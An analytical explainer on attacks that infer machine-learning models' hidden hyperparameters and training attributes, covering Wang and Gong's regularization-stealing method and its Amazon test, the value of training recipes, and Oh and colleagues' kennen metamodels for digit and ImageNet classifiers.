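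Many networks also contain normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through them to a standard size. Doubling all the weights just before such a layer therefore has no effect on the output. For these weights the loss is flat in the direction of w, so its gradient b is perpendicular to w and cannot cancel the gradient of an L2 penalty, which points along w. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) states that the penalized objective consequently has no stationary point unless those weights are zero. In the attack, aᵀb is zero, so the formula returns λ̂ = 0 whatever the true λ. An attacker would have to rely on other weights, such as those of an output layer with no normalization after it.

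Wang and Gong acknowledge that modern deep networks often use dropout instead of an L1 or L2 penalty. Dropout has a regularizing effect, so an attacker might hope to describe it with an equivalent λ. Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 digit classifiers without weight decay, at dropout rates from 0 to 50%, and fitted an L2 penalty to each. All the estimates were positive, even for networks without dropout, but the penalty explained only a small part of the loss gradient. They then retrained ten of the networks with the fitted penalty in place of dropout, and it did not improve accuracy. The median test accuracy was 97.85%, against 98.35% with dropout and 97.86% with neither.

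An attacker could take a poor fit as a sign that the estimated hyperparameter is unreliable, but a good fit doesn't guarantee that the estimate is accurate. With the rounded ridge weights, the fitted penalty explains 99.9% of the squared loss gradient, yet λ̂ is 11% too high.

Applying weight decay inside the optimizer changes the equation itself. AdamW, a widely used optimizer for language models, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step instead of adding a penalty to the objective. λ and the learning rate together set that fraction. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, studied training that uses the full dataset at every step. They proved that, under certain conditions on its settings, if AdamW converges, the point it reaches satisfies the optimality conditions for minimizing the unpenalized loss with no weight larger than 1/λ in absolute value.

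On the three ridge examples with λ = 0.8, this caps the weights at 1.25 and gives the solution (0.875, 1.25). The ridge formula would return 0.34 for λ, but the attacker could calculate the true value from the largest weight, as 1/1.25 = 0.8, without any training data. With λ = 0.5, the cap is 2, which neither weight reaches. The larger weight is 1.67, so the attacker learns only that λ is at most 0.6.

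Xie and Li's experiments suggest that an attack based on their result would be fragile, though they did not propose one. They trained a small two-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with λ set to 1 and 2. The largest weight stayed within the predicted limit under three of the four optimizer settings but exceeded it under AdamW's default settings. Xie and Li also think the weights are unlikely to reach the limit when gradients are very noisy, which is common when each training step uses a small batch of data.

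## Cheaper training on Amazon Machine Learning

Wang and Gong proposed using their attack to pay less for training a model on a commercial platform. The customer has the platform tune λ on a small sample of the data and infers the chosen value from the resulting weights. The customer then pays for a single round of training on all the data with that λ. Wang and Gong called this strategy Train-Steal-Retrain and tried it in simulations and on Amazon Machine Learning.

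### Three ways to buy a model

The strategy depends on the platform selling both an expensive product that includes a hidden search for λ and a cheap one for which the customer supplies λ. Wang and Gong compare three ways of using them:

- M1 (full tuning): buy the expensive product for all the data.
- M2 (sample only): buy the expensive product for a random sample and use the resulting model.
- M3 (train-steal-retrain): buy the expensive product for a random sample, infer λ, then buy the cheap product for all the data.

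Suppose M1 costs T times as much as one round of training on all the data. If cost is proportional to the amount of data and the customer samples a fraction q of it, M3 costs qT for the sample plus 1 for the final round, so it cuts the cost of M1 by a factor of T/(qT + 1). In the earlier example, each of the 35 tuning rounds uses four-fifths of the data and the final round uses all of it, so T is 35 × 4/5 + 1 = 29. A 3% sample would then cut the cost by a factor of about 16. The factor can't exceed 29, however small the sample, because the customer still pays for the final round.

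Wang and Gong simulated all three with the same half-and-half data split and five-fold cross-validation as in their rounding tests. The table gives the results for M3. In the last row, the platform rounds the weights to one decimal before sharing them, so the customer needs a larger sample.

| Dataset and algorithm | Sample | Examples in sample | Speedup over M1 | Difference in test performance from M1 |
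|---|---|---|---|---|
| UJIIndoor, ridge regression | 3% | about 300 | about 8 | almost none |
| Bank, support vector machine (squared hinge) | 1% | about 230 | about 15 | almost none |
| Bank, same algorithm, rounded weights | 10% | about 2,300 | 6 | about 0.1% or less |

M2 did worse than M3 for the same money. On UJIIndoor, it matched M3's speedup with a 10% sample, but its test error differed from M1's by about 4%. Wang and Gong explain that an unrepresentative sample harms M2 through both the choice of λ and the weights. In M3 it affects only λ, and the algorithms are fairly insensitive to small changes in λ.

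On synthetic data, M3's speedup increased with the size of the training set. Wang and Gong attribute this to tuning time rising faster than the amount of data. Another, simpler reason may be that a few hundred examples are enough to choose λ, so q shrinks as the dataset grows and the speedup approaches T.

### The test on Amazon

For the real test, Wang and Gong trained a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on the Bank data. M3 went as follows:

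1. They tuned and trained a model on 3% of the training data, or about 680 examples.
2. They sent the model 200 queries, at $0.0001 each, and extracted its weights with the equation-solving attack of Tramèr and colleagues.
3. They calculated λ from the weights and the sample.
4. They trained a new model on all the training data with that λ.

They gave M2 a 15% sample so that it would cost about the same as M3.

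| Method | Total cost | Accuracy loss relative to M1 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | $1.02 | – |
| M2 | $0.15 | 5.1% |
| M3 | $0.16 | 0.92% |

If M1's model were 90% accurate, for example, these losses would put M2's at 85.4% and M3's at 89.2%. Wang and Gong give one figure per method, so it is hard to say how much the results would vary between samples.

The paper doesn't break down the costs, but 15% of $1.02 is $0.15, which suggests that costs were roughly proportional to the amount of data. In that case, M3's 16 cents were about 3 cents for tuning on the sample, 2 cents for the queries and 11 cents for the final round.

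Wang and Gong did the tuning with SigOpt, a service separate from Amazon. SigOpt gave them a free access token, so the $1.02 leaves out whatever it would have charged a paying customer. *Automating model tuning and hyperparameter optimization with SigOpt*, by SigOpt's head of marketing, Payton, describes how the service worked with a neural network. The customer's code requests a set of values from SigOpt, trains a model with them and reports the score. After repeating this many times, it fetches the best values. The customer can therefore see every value SigOpt tries, including the best ones. If the set-up was similar in 2017, Wang and Gong already had access to the λ they later inferred.

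Amazon's own records would also have shown λ, since the AWS reference lists the amount of regularization among the training parameters in a model's record. The experiment is good evidence of what the method costs and that it works on weights extracted from a commercial service, but it doesn't show that anyone obtained a λ that Amazon was hiding.

### Moving λ from a sample to the full data

It may seem odd that a λ chosen on 3% of the data should suit all of it, since a model trained on more data is less likely to overfit. Wang and Gong's explanation is that the sample changes the chosen λ only slightly. For ridge regression, there is a more precise reason. Suppose each label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, and that the true weights are themselves random draws centred on zero. On average, the most accurate predictions then come from

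λ = variance of the noise / variance of the true weights

The best λ does not depend on the number of examples. If the noise has variance 1 and the weights have variance 0.5, the best λ is 2, whether there are 300 examples or 10,000. More data still weakens the penalty's influence, because each new example adds to the loss while the penalty stays the same.

This holds for Wang and Gong's summed loss, but not for software that averages the loss over the examples. Averaging divides the loss by the number of examples, n, so λ must also be divided by n to keep the same minimum. In the example, λ/n is 0.0067 for 300 examples and 0.0002 for 10,000. Someone who tunes on a 3% sample with an averaged loss should therefore multiply the hyperparameter they find by 0.03 before training on all the data.

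Wang and Gong's formula, as written, returns the λ for a summed loss. On a platform that averages the loss, the attacker would have to divide that λ by the number of examples in the full dataset before entering it. If Amazon averaged the loss, skipping this step in the Amazon test would have made the penalty about 22,600 times too strong. In its description of the regularization setting, AWS does not specify whether the service summed or averaged the loss, and Wang and Gong do not discuss rescaling.

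### Who benefits, and who loses

Wang and Gong list three conditions for a customer to gain from train-steal-retrain:

- A small fraction of the data is enough to find a good λ.
- The customer lacks the computing power or the expertise to find λ locally.
- A model trained entirely on the small fraction would not be accurate enough.

The first and third depend on the data, and the simulations suggest that both can hold. The second is harder to satisfy. The Amazon sample had about 680 examples and 16 features, and an ordinary laptop can tune a logistic regression of that size. Wang and Gong reply that with very large datasets, even 1% may be too much to process locally. But the attacker must still process the sample once to calculate the slope of the loss, although this avoids dozens of rounds of training. The attack itself also requires some expertise, and Wang and Gong suggest that someone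 could offer it as a service to customers who have none.

Most of the saving comes from tuning on a sample, which requires no attack if the customer can see λ. Based on the cost breakdown above, a customer who could see λ after tuning on the 3% sample would have paid about 14 cents instead of 16. Stealing λ is therefore useful only on a platform that tunes it and hides it from the customer.

The comparison also omits an obvious fourth method, training once on all the data with a default λ, which would have cost about 11 cents on Amazon. Wang and Gong show that accuracy can depend heavily on λ, using the Madelon dataset, which has 500 features. But Bank has only 16 features and far more examples, so its λ may matter much less. The rounding result also suggests this, because M3 came within about 0.1% of M1 on Bank even though rounding generally makes the estimate of λ worse. A default λ might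 therefore have done equally well.

"Stealing" is a strong word for this attack. The attacker owns the training data, pays for every round of training and gets a hyperparameter value that suits that dataset and probably few others. The platform loses part of a tuning fee, which in the Amazon test came to 86 cents. It could avoid the loss by pricing the search differently, for instance with a minimum charge.

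### What became of the platform

Amazon Machine Learning is closed to new users, and AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?* directs customers to its successor, SageMaker AI, which offers hyperparameter tuning as a product. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Automatic Model Tuning*, a tuning job launches many training jobs with different combinations of hyperparameters and uses the completed ones to choose the next combination. Slides from AWS (2019) show the results as a list of each model's hyperparameter values and score. A SageMaker customer can therefore tune on a sample, read off the best values and reuse them.

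SageMaker can also calculate certain hyperparameters for its linear models if customers leave them on "auto", according to AWS's *Linear learner hyperparameters*. This is the closest thing to the hidden search in Wang and Gong's account, although customers can choose the values themselves. The attack now seems to have little use on Amazon's platform, but other companies' platforms may work differently.

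### What a training recipe is worth now

A secret hyperparameter is worth at most what it would cost to find an equally good value some other way. For small language models, that cost can be modest. *(A)iSpy*, whose method requires a compromised training system, estimates that finding competitive settings for the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-7B would take two GPUs up to 485 hours, or about 20 days. The estimate assumes that a competitor tries all 2,496 combinations of settings for 700 steps each. For the smallest model in the comparison, with 82 million parameters, the same search takes 12 hours.

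At rental prices for other GPUs, the 970 GPU-hours used in *(A)iSpy* would cost roughly $800 to $1,700. The bill in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) was $88.60 for 109 hours on RTX 4090 cards, or about 81 cents an hour, while *Balancing the Budget* (2025) gives about $1.75 an hour for an L40S.

Few people would try every combination, though. *(A)iSpy* also describes a search that chooses the learning rate first and then the other settings, and estimates that it takes about 57,000 steps for a seven-billion-parameter model. At the same two seconds per step, that is 32 GPU-hours, or $26 to $55. Real projects use more compute than this search but less than trying every combination. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026), which compares small models for extracting merchants' names from bank transactions, used about 657 GPU-hours on one desktop workstation for 23 training runs and their evaluation.

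Pretraining a large model from scratch costs far more, and developers can't afford to repeat it with different settings, so they tune small models and extrapolate. In an early demonstration of this approach, tuning a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters cost 7% as much as pretraining it, according to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025).

The share can now be much smaller. In *Let's Scale Step by Step*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) chose the learning rate for a model with 155 billion parameters from five runs of a model with 10.8 billion. They trained the small model on about 500 billion tokens, tracked how the best learning rate changed during training, and extended the trend to 10 trillion tokens. The full run took about 98 times as much computing as the five small runs together, so the search added about 1%. Training was stable, but they could not check whether the predicted learning rate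 was the best, because that would have required several full-size runs.

One percent of the cost of a large run is still a lot of money. The small runs took 6.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. If the GPUs ran at a quarter of their peak speed and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour, the runs would have cost about $110,000 to $220,000. Someone who stole the learning rate could save that much, provided they wanted to train a very similar model on a similar amount of data.

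But they might not need to steal it, because researchers publish formulas for these settings. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models using nearly a million GPU-hours, worth over $1 million, and fitted

learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

batch size = 0.58 × D^(0.571)

where N is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, and D is the number of training tokens. For a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, this gives a learning rate of 0.0016 and a batch of 1.1 million tokens. In their test, the formula's settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the best that an exhaustive search found. They also found that the loss is nearly flat around the best settings, so a competitor with roughly the right values loses little by not knowing the exact ones.

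Published formulas don't always transfer well. Yandex compared its own predictions with those of a formula from another developer's technical report while training the model described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). After a rough adjustment for differences in the training schedule, the formula gave a learning rate of 0.00032. Yandex's own experiments gave 0.00051 or 0.00082, depending on which data it used to measure the loss. At the predicted learning rate, the model needed an extra stabilization method.

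The formulas can even give opposite trends. Li and colleagues' learning rate rises with the amount of data, whereas in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) it falls with the cube root of the number of training steps. This may be partly because Li and colleagues also increase the batch size as the data grows, and larger batches generally allow higher learning rates. A stolen learning rate is of limited use without the batch size and the length of the training run.

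How to rescale weight decay, the modern counterpart of λ, is just as unsettled. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) lists three published rules. The first makes weight decay inversely proportional to dataset size, like λ/n for an averaged loss. The second makes it inversely proportional to the square root of dataset size times model size, and the third to the model's width, regardless of the dataset. A competitor who learned a large model's weight decay would have to pick one of these rules to use that value at another scale.

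Automation is reducing search costs further, at least for settings that affect training speed. *ATTUNE* (2026) describes AI agents that tune such settings in public training recipes. For the language model GLM-4.5, the faster recipe took 0.9 days of training to save as much computing as the search had used, compared with 7.6 days for random search.

The larger expense is finding out what to train. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The share was 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Knowing which architecture and data worked for a competitor could save much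 more of that spending than knowing its learning rate, which would save very little.

Denain and Wu say that companies can catch up partly by analysing a model's behaviour, as well as through publications, rumours and training on a leading model's outputs. If these methods save a lot of experimentation, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their computing on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not clearly fit it, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

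## Predicting twelve attributes of handwritten-digit classifiers

Oh and colleagues used supervised learning to predict a network's attributes, such as its optimizer and number of layers, from its outputs. They trained a metamodel on the outputs of thousands of networks whose attributes were known, and called their methods kennen, German for "to know". The optimizer and number of layers are not terms in the objective, so an attacker cannot solve for them as Wang and Gong solved for λ.

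### An earlier classifier trained on classifiers

In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013), Ateniese, Felici and colleagues had already trained one classifier on others, but only to infer what kind of data the others had learned from. One test was to detect whether all the speakers in a speech recognizer's training data had an Indian accent. This type of recognizer stores a list of numbers for each phoneme, or basic speech sound. A decision tree trained on these lists classified 91% of the test phonemes correctly, and 97% when limited to the five phonemes that differed most between accents. In a second test, a decision tree inferred with 96% accuracy whether classifiers of internet traffic had learned from visits to Google. These percentages are for single phonemes and data points, so they don't show how often the method would be right about a whole classifier.

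Ateniese and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the classifier, including its internals, and knows which algorithm produced it. In Oh and colleagues' work, the attacker can only send queries, and tries to infer the architecture and optimizer as well as the training data.

### Eleven thousand digit classifiers

The networks all classify images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. They share a basic design. Convolutional layers slide small filters over the image to detect local patterns, and fully connected layers then combine the results into a probability for each of the ten digits. Oh and colleagues varied or derived twelve attributes:

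- **Architecture:** the activation function (ReLU, PReLU, ELU or tanh), dropout (yes or no), max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block (yes or no), the width of the filters, or kernel size (3 or 5 pixels), the number of convolutional layers (2, 3 or 4), the number of fully connected layers (2, 3 or 4), the number of parameters (eight sizes, from about 16,000 to 2.1 million), and whether the model is an ensemble of several networks (yes or no).
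- **Optimization:** the optimizer (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, and two variants that adapt the step size for each weight, ADAM and RMSprop) and the batch size (64, 128 or 256).
- **Training data:** the part of MNIST used for training (all of it, one of two halves or one of four quarters) and the amount of data (all, half or a quarter).

Nine of the twelve attributes can be set independently, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 18,144 combinations. The number of parameters and the amount of data follow from the other settings. Oh and colleagues trained 10,000 networks with randomly chosen combinations and random seeds, which took about five minutes each, or 40 days in total on one GPU. They discarded those with less than 98% accuracy on validation images, which left 8,582. They then combined networks with the same settings but different seeds into ensembles, bringing the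 collection to 11,282 models. They used 5,000 of these as the meta-training set and another 1,000 as black boxes.

### Three ways to question a network

The simplest metamodel, kennen-o, works from the outputs for a fixed set of ordinary images. The attacker picks 100 validation images at random and sends the same ones, in the same order, to every network in the meta-training set. Each network returns ten probabilities per image, or 1,000 numbers in all. A neural network with two hidden layers takes these numbers and predicts all twelve attributes at once. Training adjusts its weights θ to minimize

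average over networks f of Σₐ L(mₐ(f(x₁), …, f(x₁₀₀)), yₐ)

Here x₁ to x₁₀₀ are the images, mₐ is the metamodel's prediction for attribute a, and yₐ is the correct value. L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the metamodel gave to the correct value. The attacker needs to know nothing about the inside of the networks except their attributes, so the method also works for models that are not neural networks.

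The second method, kennen-i, has no separate metamodel. The attacker designs a single image that makes the digit classifier itself reveal an attribute. For max-pooling, the aim is an image that networks with max-pooling classify as a 1 and networks without it classify as a 0. The attacker minimizes

average over networks f of L(f(x), yₐ)

by changing the pixels of the image x, while the networks stay fixed. Suppose that at first a network with max-pooling gives the image a 10% probability of being a 1, and a network without it gives a 5% probability of being a 0. Their losses are 2.3 and 3.0. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the average loss and changes the pixels slightly to reduce it. If repeated changes raise the two probabilities to 90% and 80%, the losses drop to 0.11 and 0.22. The attacker then sends the finished image to the black box and looks at which digit comes back.

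This takes one query, and the service only has to return a label. But each image reveals only one attribute, and it can distinguish at most ten values of that attribute because there are ten digits. To calculate the effect of each pixel, the attacker needs access to the inside of the meta-training networks, which they have, but not the black box.

The third method, kennen-io, combines the other two by using 100 designed images and a metamodel that interprets the outputs. The attacker minimizes the same objective as in kennen-o, but over the images as well as θ. Oh and colleagues first trained the metamodel on ordinary images for 200 passes. For another 200 passes, they alternated between improving the images and the metamodel, switching every 50 passes.

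Designed images do not look like normal digits, so a provider that monitors queries could notice them. The queries in kennen-o are ordinary digits, which are much harder to detect.

### How often the predictions were right

The table gives each method's percentage accuracy on the 1,000 black boxes. Oh and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each value of an attribute and then averaged the results, so a metamodel could not score well by always choosing the most common value.

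| Attribute | Chance | kennen-o | kennen-i | kennen-io |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | 25.0 | 80.6 | 43.5 | 88.4 |
| Dropout | 50.0 | 94.6 | 77.0 | 95.8 |
| Max-pooling | 50.0 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 99.5 |
| Kernel size | 50.0 | 84.6 | 88.5 | 97.7 |
| Convolutional layers | 33.3 | 67.1 | 54.5 | 80.3 |
| Fully connected layers | 33.3 | 77.3 | 41.0 | 80.2 |
| Number of parameters | 12.5 | 41.7 | 32.3 | 45.2 |
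| Ensemble | 50.0 | 54.0 | 46.5 | 60.2 |
| Optimizer | 33.3 | 71.8 | 45.7 | 79.3 |
| Batch size | 33.3 | 50.4 | 37.0 | 54.3 |
| Amount of data | 33.3 | 73.8 | 42.6 | 84.8 |
| Part of the data | 14.3 | 90.0 | 29.3 | 95.6 |
| Average | 34.9 | 73.4 | 52.7 | 80.1 |

(The paper's text gives 71.8% instead of 73.8% for kennen-o on the amount of data, but only 73.8% fits the average.)

Because chance accuracy differs between attributes, results are easier to compare as the share of the gap between chance and 100% that a method closes. Kennen-io closes 99% of the gap for max-pooling, 95% for the part of the data used for training and 69% for the optimizer, but only 31% for the batch size and 20% for ensembles. It therefore infers the optimizer fairly reliably, but its predictions of batch size are closer to informed guesses.

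The part of the data each network had trained on was surprisingly easy to identify. Presumably, networks that learn from the same 15,000 images make similar errors and have similar near misses. The metamodel was probably not just detecting which images a network had memorized, because the 100 queries in kennen-o were validation images. But it had trained on many networks for each of the seven parts, so it only had to pick among known datasets, which is much easier than describing an unknown one.

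An attacker could learn more about some attributes than the results show, because the metamodel predicts each one separately. Anyone who knows which part of the data a network used also knows how much data it used. Deriving the amount from kennen-io's predictions of the part would give an accuracy of at least 89%, compared with 84.8% for predicting the amount directly. The number of parameters depends almost entirely on max-pooling, the kernel size and the two layer counts. If errors in these four were independent, kennen-io would get all of them right about 63% of the time, well above its 45.2% accuracy when it predicts the number of parameters directly.

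Predicting all the settings together is harder. On the same assumption, kennen-io would get all nine independent settings right for about 22% of black boxes, compared with 1 in 18,144 for random guessing. An attacker would still usually have at least one setting wrong, most often the batch size.

### How much each answer reveals

A service can partly protect itself by returning less information. However, kennen-o performed almost as well with rankings of the digits as with full probabilities. Its average accuracy was 39.5%, close to chance, when given only the most likely digit, but 54.4% when given only the least likely one.

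The least likely digit is more informative because good classifiers nearly always agree on the most likely one. Every network in the collection is at least 98% accurate, so any two of them return the same label for at least 96 of 100 typical images. Training doesn't favor any particular order among the wrong digits, so their order can vary with the network's design. Two networks may both identify a 7 correctly while one gives the lowest probability to 0 and the other to 6. Oh and colleagues also found that most of the improvement from longer rankings comes with the second digit, and that each further digit adds less.

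If the service returns only the top label, querying it with 100 ordinary images reveals almost nothing about how a network was trained. Accuracy was 36.1% for the optimizer and 35.3% for the batch size, barely above the 33.3% expected by chance. Kennen-i, which designs a single image for each attribute, is more accurate on average (52.7%) and predicts max-pooling and kernel size with 94.8% and 88.5% accuracy. Oh and colleagues suspect that it does well on these two attributes because both affect how a network processes the spatial structure of an image. The optimizer and batch size have no such direct connection to the image, and kennen-i predicts them with only 45.7% and 37.0% accuracy. Withholding scores therefore hides the training procedure better than it hides the architecture, at least from these methods.

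For two attributes, kennen-o was more accurate when given rankings instead of probabilities. Its accuracy was 62.4% rather than 54.0% for detecting ensembles, and 44.1% rather than 41.7% for predicting the number of parameters. The probabilities determine the ranking, so they contain at least as much information. The metamodel must have failed to use some of it, perhaps because it has about two million weights and only 5,000 training examples. The 62.4% for ensembles is also higher than kennen-io's 60.2%. The paper describes kennen-io as the best method for every attribute, but Oh and colleagues corrected this to "all but one" on their conference poster.

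Accuracy stopped improving at about 500 queries for kennen-o and about 1,000 for kennen-io. The attacker's choice of ordinary images hardly matters. Oh and colleagues repeated kennen-o with 100 different random sets of images at each of three sizes, and the standard deviation of its accuracy was at most 1.2 percentage points. None of these sets made kennen-o as accurate as kennen-io with the same number of queries.

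The number of meta-training models limits the attack more than the number of queries does. Oh and colleagues tried between 100 and 5,000 models, and accuracy was still rising at 5,000, although more slowly. An attacker needs more GPU time to train more models, while a few hundred extra queries would cost cents at the prices Amazon once charged.

### Black boxes unlike the training models

In the main test, the black boxes came from the same collection as the meta-training models. Oh and colleagues note that prediction can become arbitrarily easy when the meta-training set includes the black box or something close to it. Based on how they sampled the networks and built the ensembles, roughly two in five black boxes probably had exactly the same settings as at least one meta-training model. Some black boxes may also have belonged to ensembles in the meta-training set.

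They therefore ran harder tests in which the black boxes had values that no meta-training model had. For example, they trained the metamodel only on networks optimized with SGD or ADAM and tested it on networks optimized with RMSprop. The metamodel could not have named RMSprop, so they left the optimizer out of the score and measured accuracy on the other attributes. They report the result as

normalized accuracy = (accuracy in the harder test − chance) / (accuracy in the main test − chance)

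A value of 100% means that the metamodel did as well as in the main test, and 0% means that it did no better than chance.

| Meta-training models | Black boxes | kennen-o | kennen-io |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 convolutional layers | 4 convolutional layers | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 2 or 3 layers of each type | 4 layers of each type | 77.1% | 80.7% |
| SGD or ADAM | RMSprop | 83.0% | 88.5% |
| SGD or ADAM, batches of 64 or 128 | RMSprop, batches of 256 | 64.2% | 70.0% |
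| Two quarters of the data | The other two quarters | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| A quarter of the data | Half or all of the data | 81.7% | 86.8% |

In the hardest case, where both the optimizer and the batch size were new, kennen-io kept 70% of its advantage over chance, so the metamodel evidently learned more than a list of familiar combinations. The 70% figure corresponds to an accuracy of about 68% on the ten remaining attributes, down from 83% in the main test.

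Designed images generalized better than ordinary ones in every row, but it is unclear why. Oh and colleagues call this intriguing and leave the explanation to future work.

The normalized scores are reassuring about the attributes that remain, but they don't show a practical problem. If a model was trained with RMSprop, a metamodel trained without examples of RMSprop can still only predict "SGD" or "ADAM", and an attacker with no other information could not tell that the prediction was wrong. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, the attack can reveal a value only if that value appears in the meta-training set and the setting has a real influence on the model.

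The tests also changed one or two attributes at a time and always used MNIST. Accuracy falls much further when the training set is completely different. In *DREAM*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested kennen on image classifiers trained on pictures in a different style from those used to train the meta-training models, and its accuracy dropped from about 80% to about 40%, close to chance.

### Why an optimizer leaves traces

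The metamodel is unlikely to predict most attributes simply by detecting which settings produce better classifiers. The median accuracy of the digit classifiers was 98.6% or 98.7% for each activation function, for instance, and hardly differed between optimizers or batch sizes. Only the amount of data made a visible difference. The median was 99.0% for networks trained on all of MNIST and 98.5% for those trained on a quarter of it, and a sample of 100 images is too small to measure even that difference reliably.

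Oh and colleagues also looked for other evidence in the outputs using t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions and keeps similar points close together. They plotted each network as one point based on its 1,000 output numbers. Networks with tanh activations formed a cluster, as did networks trained with RMSprop, and the networks also separated clearly by dropout. With kennen-io's designed images, the clusters for max-pooling and kernel size were clearer too. The other attributes showed no obvious pattern, although the metamodel could still predict many of them.

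The metamodel confused two layers with three, or three with four, more often than two with four. It also confused neighbouring batch sizes and parameter counts more often than distant ones. Reliance on accidental quirks of particular networks would not explain this pattern, which suggests that the outputs change gradually as a network gets deeper or its training batches get larger.

The choice of optimizer can affect a neural network's outputs because training can end at different minima, whereas in ridge regression it makes no difference once training has converged. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue that different optimizers lead to minima with different properties. They trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels rearranged. Networks trained with the Shampoo optimizer represented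 the images in fewer dimensions than those trained with SGD or AdamW, even from the same starting weights.

*Same Error, Different Function* (2026) also provides evidence from outputs, though for financial forecasting models rather than digit classifiers. It compares models that have the same architecture and nearly the same error but different optimizers, and finds that they respond differently to past values, including large shocks. A metamodel could use this kind of difference even when two models are equally accurate.

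However, the 79.3% for optimizers may partly reflect Oh and colleagues' use of the same learning rate, 0.1, for every network. SGD takes steps in proportion to the slope of the loss, while ADAM and RMSprop first divide the slope by its typical recent size. The same learning rate can therefore produce much larger steps with one optimizer than with another. A model's owner would usually tune the learning rate for the chosen optimizer, which might make the resulting networks more alike. Pascanu and colleagues tuned each optimizer's settings separately and still found differences, but they measured these inside the networks.

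In *Classifying the classifier* (2020), Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues trained 16,000 image classifiers on five datasets, with learning rates that varied by a factor of 25, and tried to predict the training settings from the weights. With the architecture fixed, they could predict the optimizer, dataset, activation function and other settings fairly well, so the optimizer leaves traces even when the learning rate varies. Most of the information about the optimizer was in the biases of the convolutional layers, the constants that each filter adds to its output. Someone with only query access can't see those biases, so the result doesn't show that the optimizer would be as easy to predict from outputs.

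The exception was batch size, which Eilertsen and colleagues could not predict well even from all 92,868 weights of a network. Batch size seems to leave only a faint trace in small networks like these, so poorly chosen queries were probably not the main reason for kennen-io's weak result. Oh and colleagues may even have made batch size easier to detect than usual, because they trained every network for 100 passes over its data. A network with a batch size of 64 therefore received four times as many weight updates as one with a batch size of 256 trained on the same data, and the metamodel could have been partly detecting the number of updates.

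Eilertsen and colleagues had complete access to the weights, which is not always an advantage. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026), a theoretical paper on predicting a network's properties from its outputs for chosen inputs, points out that many different sets of weights can compute the same function. A metamodel trained on weights has to learn that these sets are equivalent, while one trained on outputs doesn't, because the outputs are identical. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024) tests a scheme very similar to kennen-io, in which training optimizes the inputs along with a small network that interprets the outputs. A more elaborate method that treats the network as a graph of connected units matched this scheme only when also given outputs for chosen inputs.

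### What the attack would cost in practice

The attacker in these experiments already knows a great deal. The training data is MNIST, the network follows a known basic design, each attribute has between two and eight possible values, and the learning rate is always the same. The metamodel only has to choose from a fixed set of options. If a network used a learning rate of 0.01, or an attribute outside that set, kennen could not identify it.

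The networks are also tiny, which made it practical for Oh and colleagues to train thousands of them. The largest has about two million parameters and trains in minutes. Even so, preparing the collection took about 11,500 times as long as training one digit classifier. An attacker who didn't need test networks could manage with about half the collection, but using the attack to avoid training a single model would still make no sense. The preparation is easier to justify if the attacker reuses the metamodel on many targets, since each new one needs only about 100 queries.

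Knowing the attributes does not give the attacker a working copy of the model, either; Oliynyk and colleagues note that this would require a separate attack. The attributes can help with such an attack, since an attacker who trains a substitute must first choose an architecture. Oh and colleagues describe their method as complementary to these attacks for this reason. In a later book chapter, Oh and colleagues (2019) also present the method as a way for users to diagnose a deployed model they can't inspect.

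If each network takes a week to train, a meta-training set of 5,000 would take almost a century to produce on the same hardware. For larger image classifiers, Oh and colleagues used 19 networks that were already available and tried to predict only the architecture family.

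## Naming the architecture family of an image classifier, and using the answer

The 19 image classifiers came with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. All of them had learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard dataset, and they belong to five families:

| Family | Design | Networks | Layers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | Small convolutional network | 2 | 26 | 42% |
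| VGG | Plain stack of layers | 4 | 11–19 | 28–31% |
| VGG-BatchNorm | VGG with normalization layers | 4 | 11–19 | 26–30% |
| ResNet | Very deep, with shortcuts around layers | 5 | 21–156 | 22–30% |
| DenseNet | Like ResNet, with many more shortcuts | 4 | 121–201 | 22–25% |

Accuracy alone would give away only the SqueezeNets, because the error rates of the other four families overlap.

Oh and colleagues used kennen-o, the version of their method that uses a network's outputs for ordinary images. They picked one network at random from each family as black boxes, trained the metamodel on the other 14 networks, and had it predict the family of each black box. They repeated this with ten random choices of black boxes and ten random sets of images. The metamodel was right 90.4% of the time with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing.

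These percentages rest on very few models. The repetitions reuse the same 19 networks, and for SqueezeNet the metamodel had to learn the family from one network and recognize the only other one. All the networks also came from one library, so if PyTorch's developers trained each family with its own settings, the metamodel may have partly recognized the settings instead of the architecture. The result is good evidence that the families differ in their outputs, but weaker evidence that the method would recognize a ResNet that a company had trained itself.

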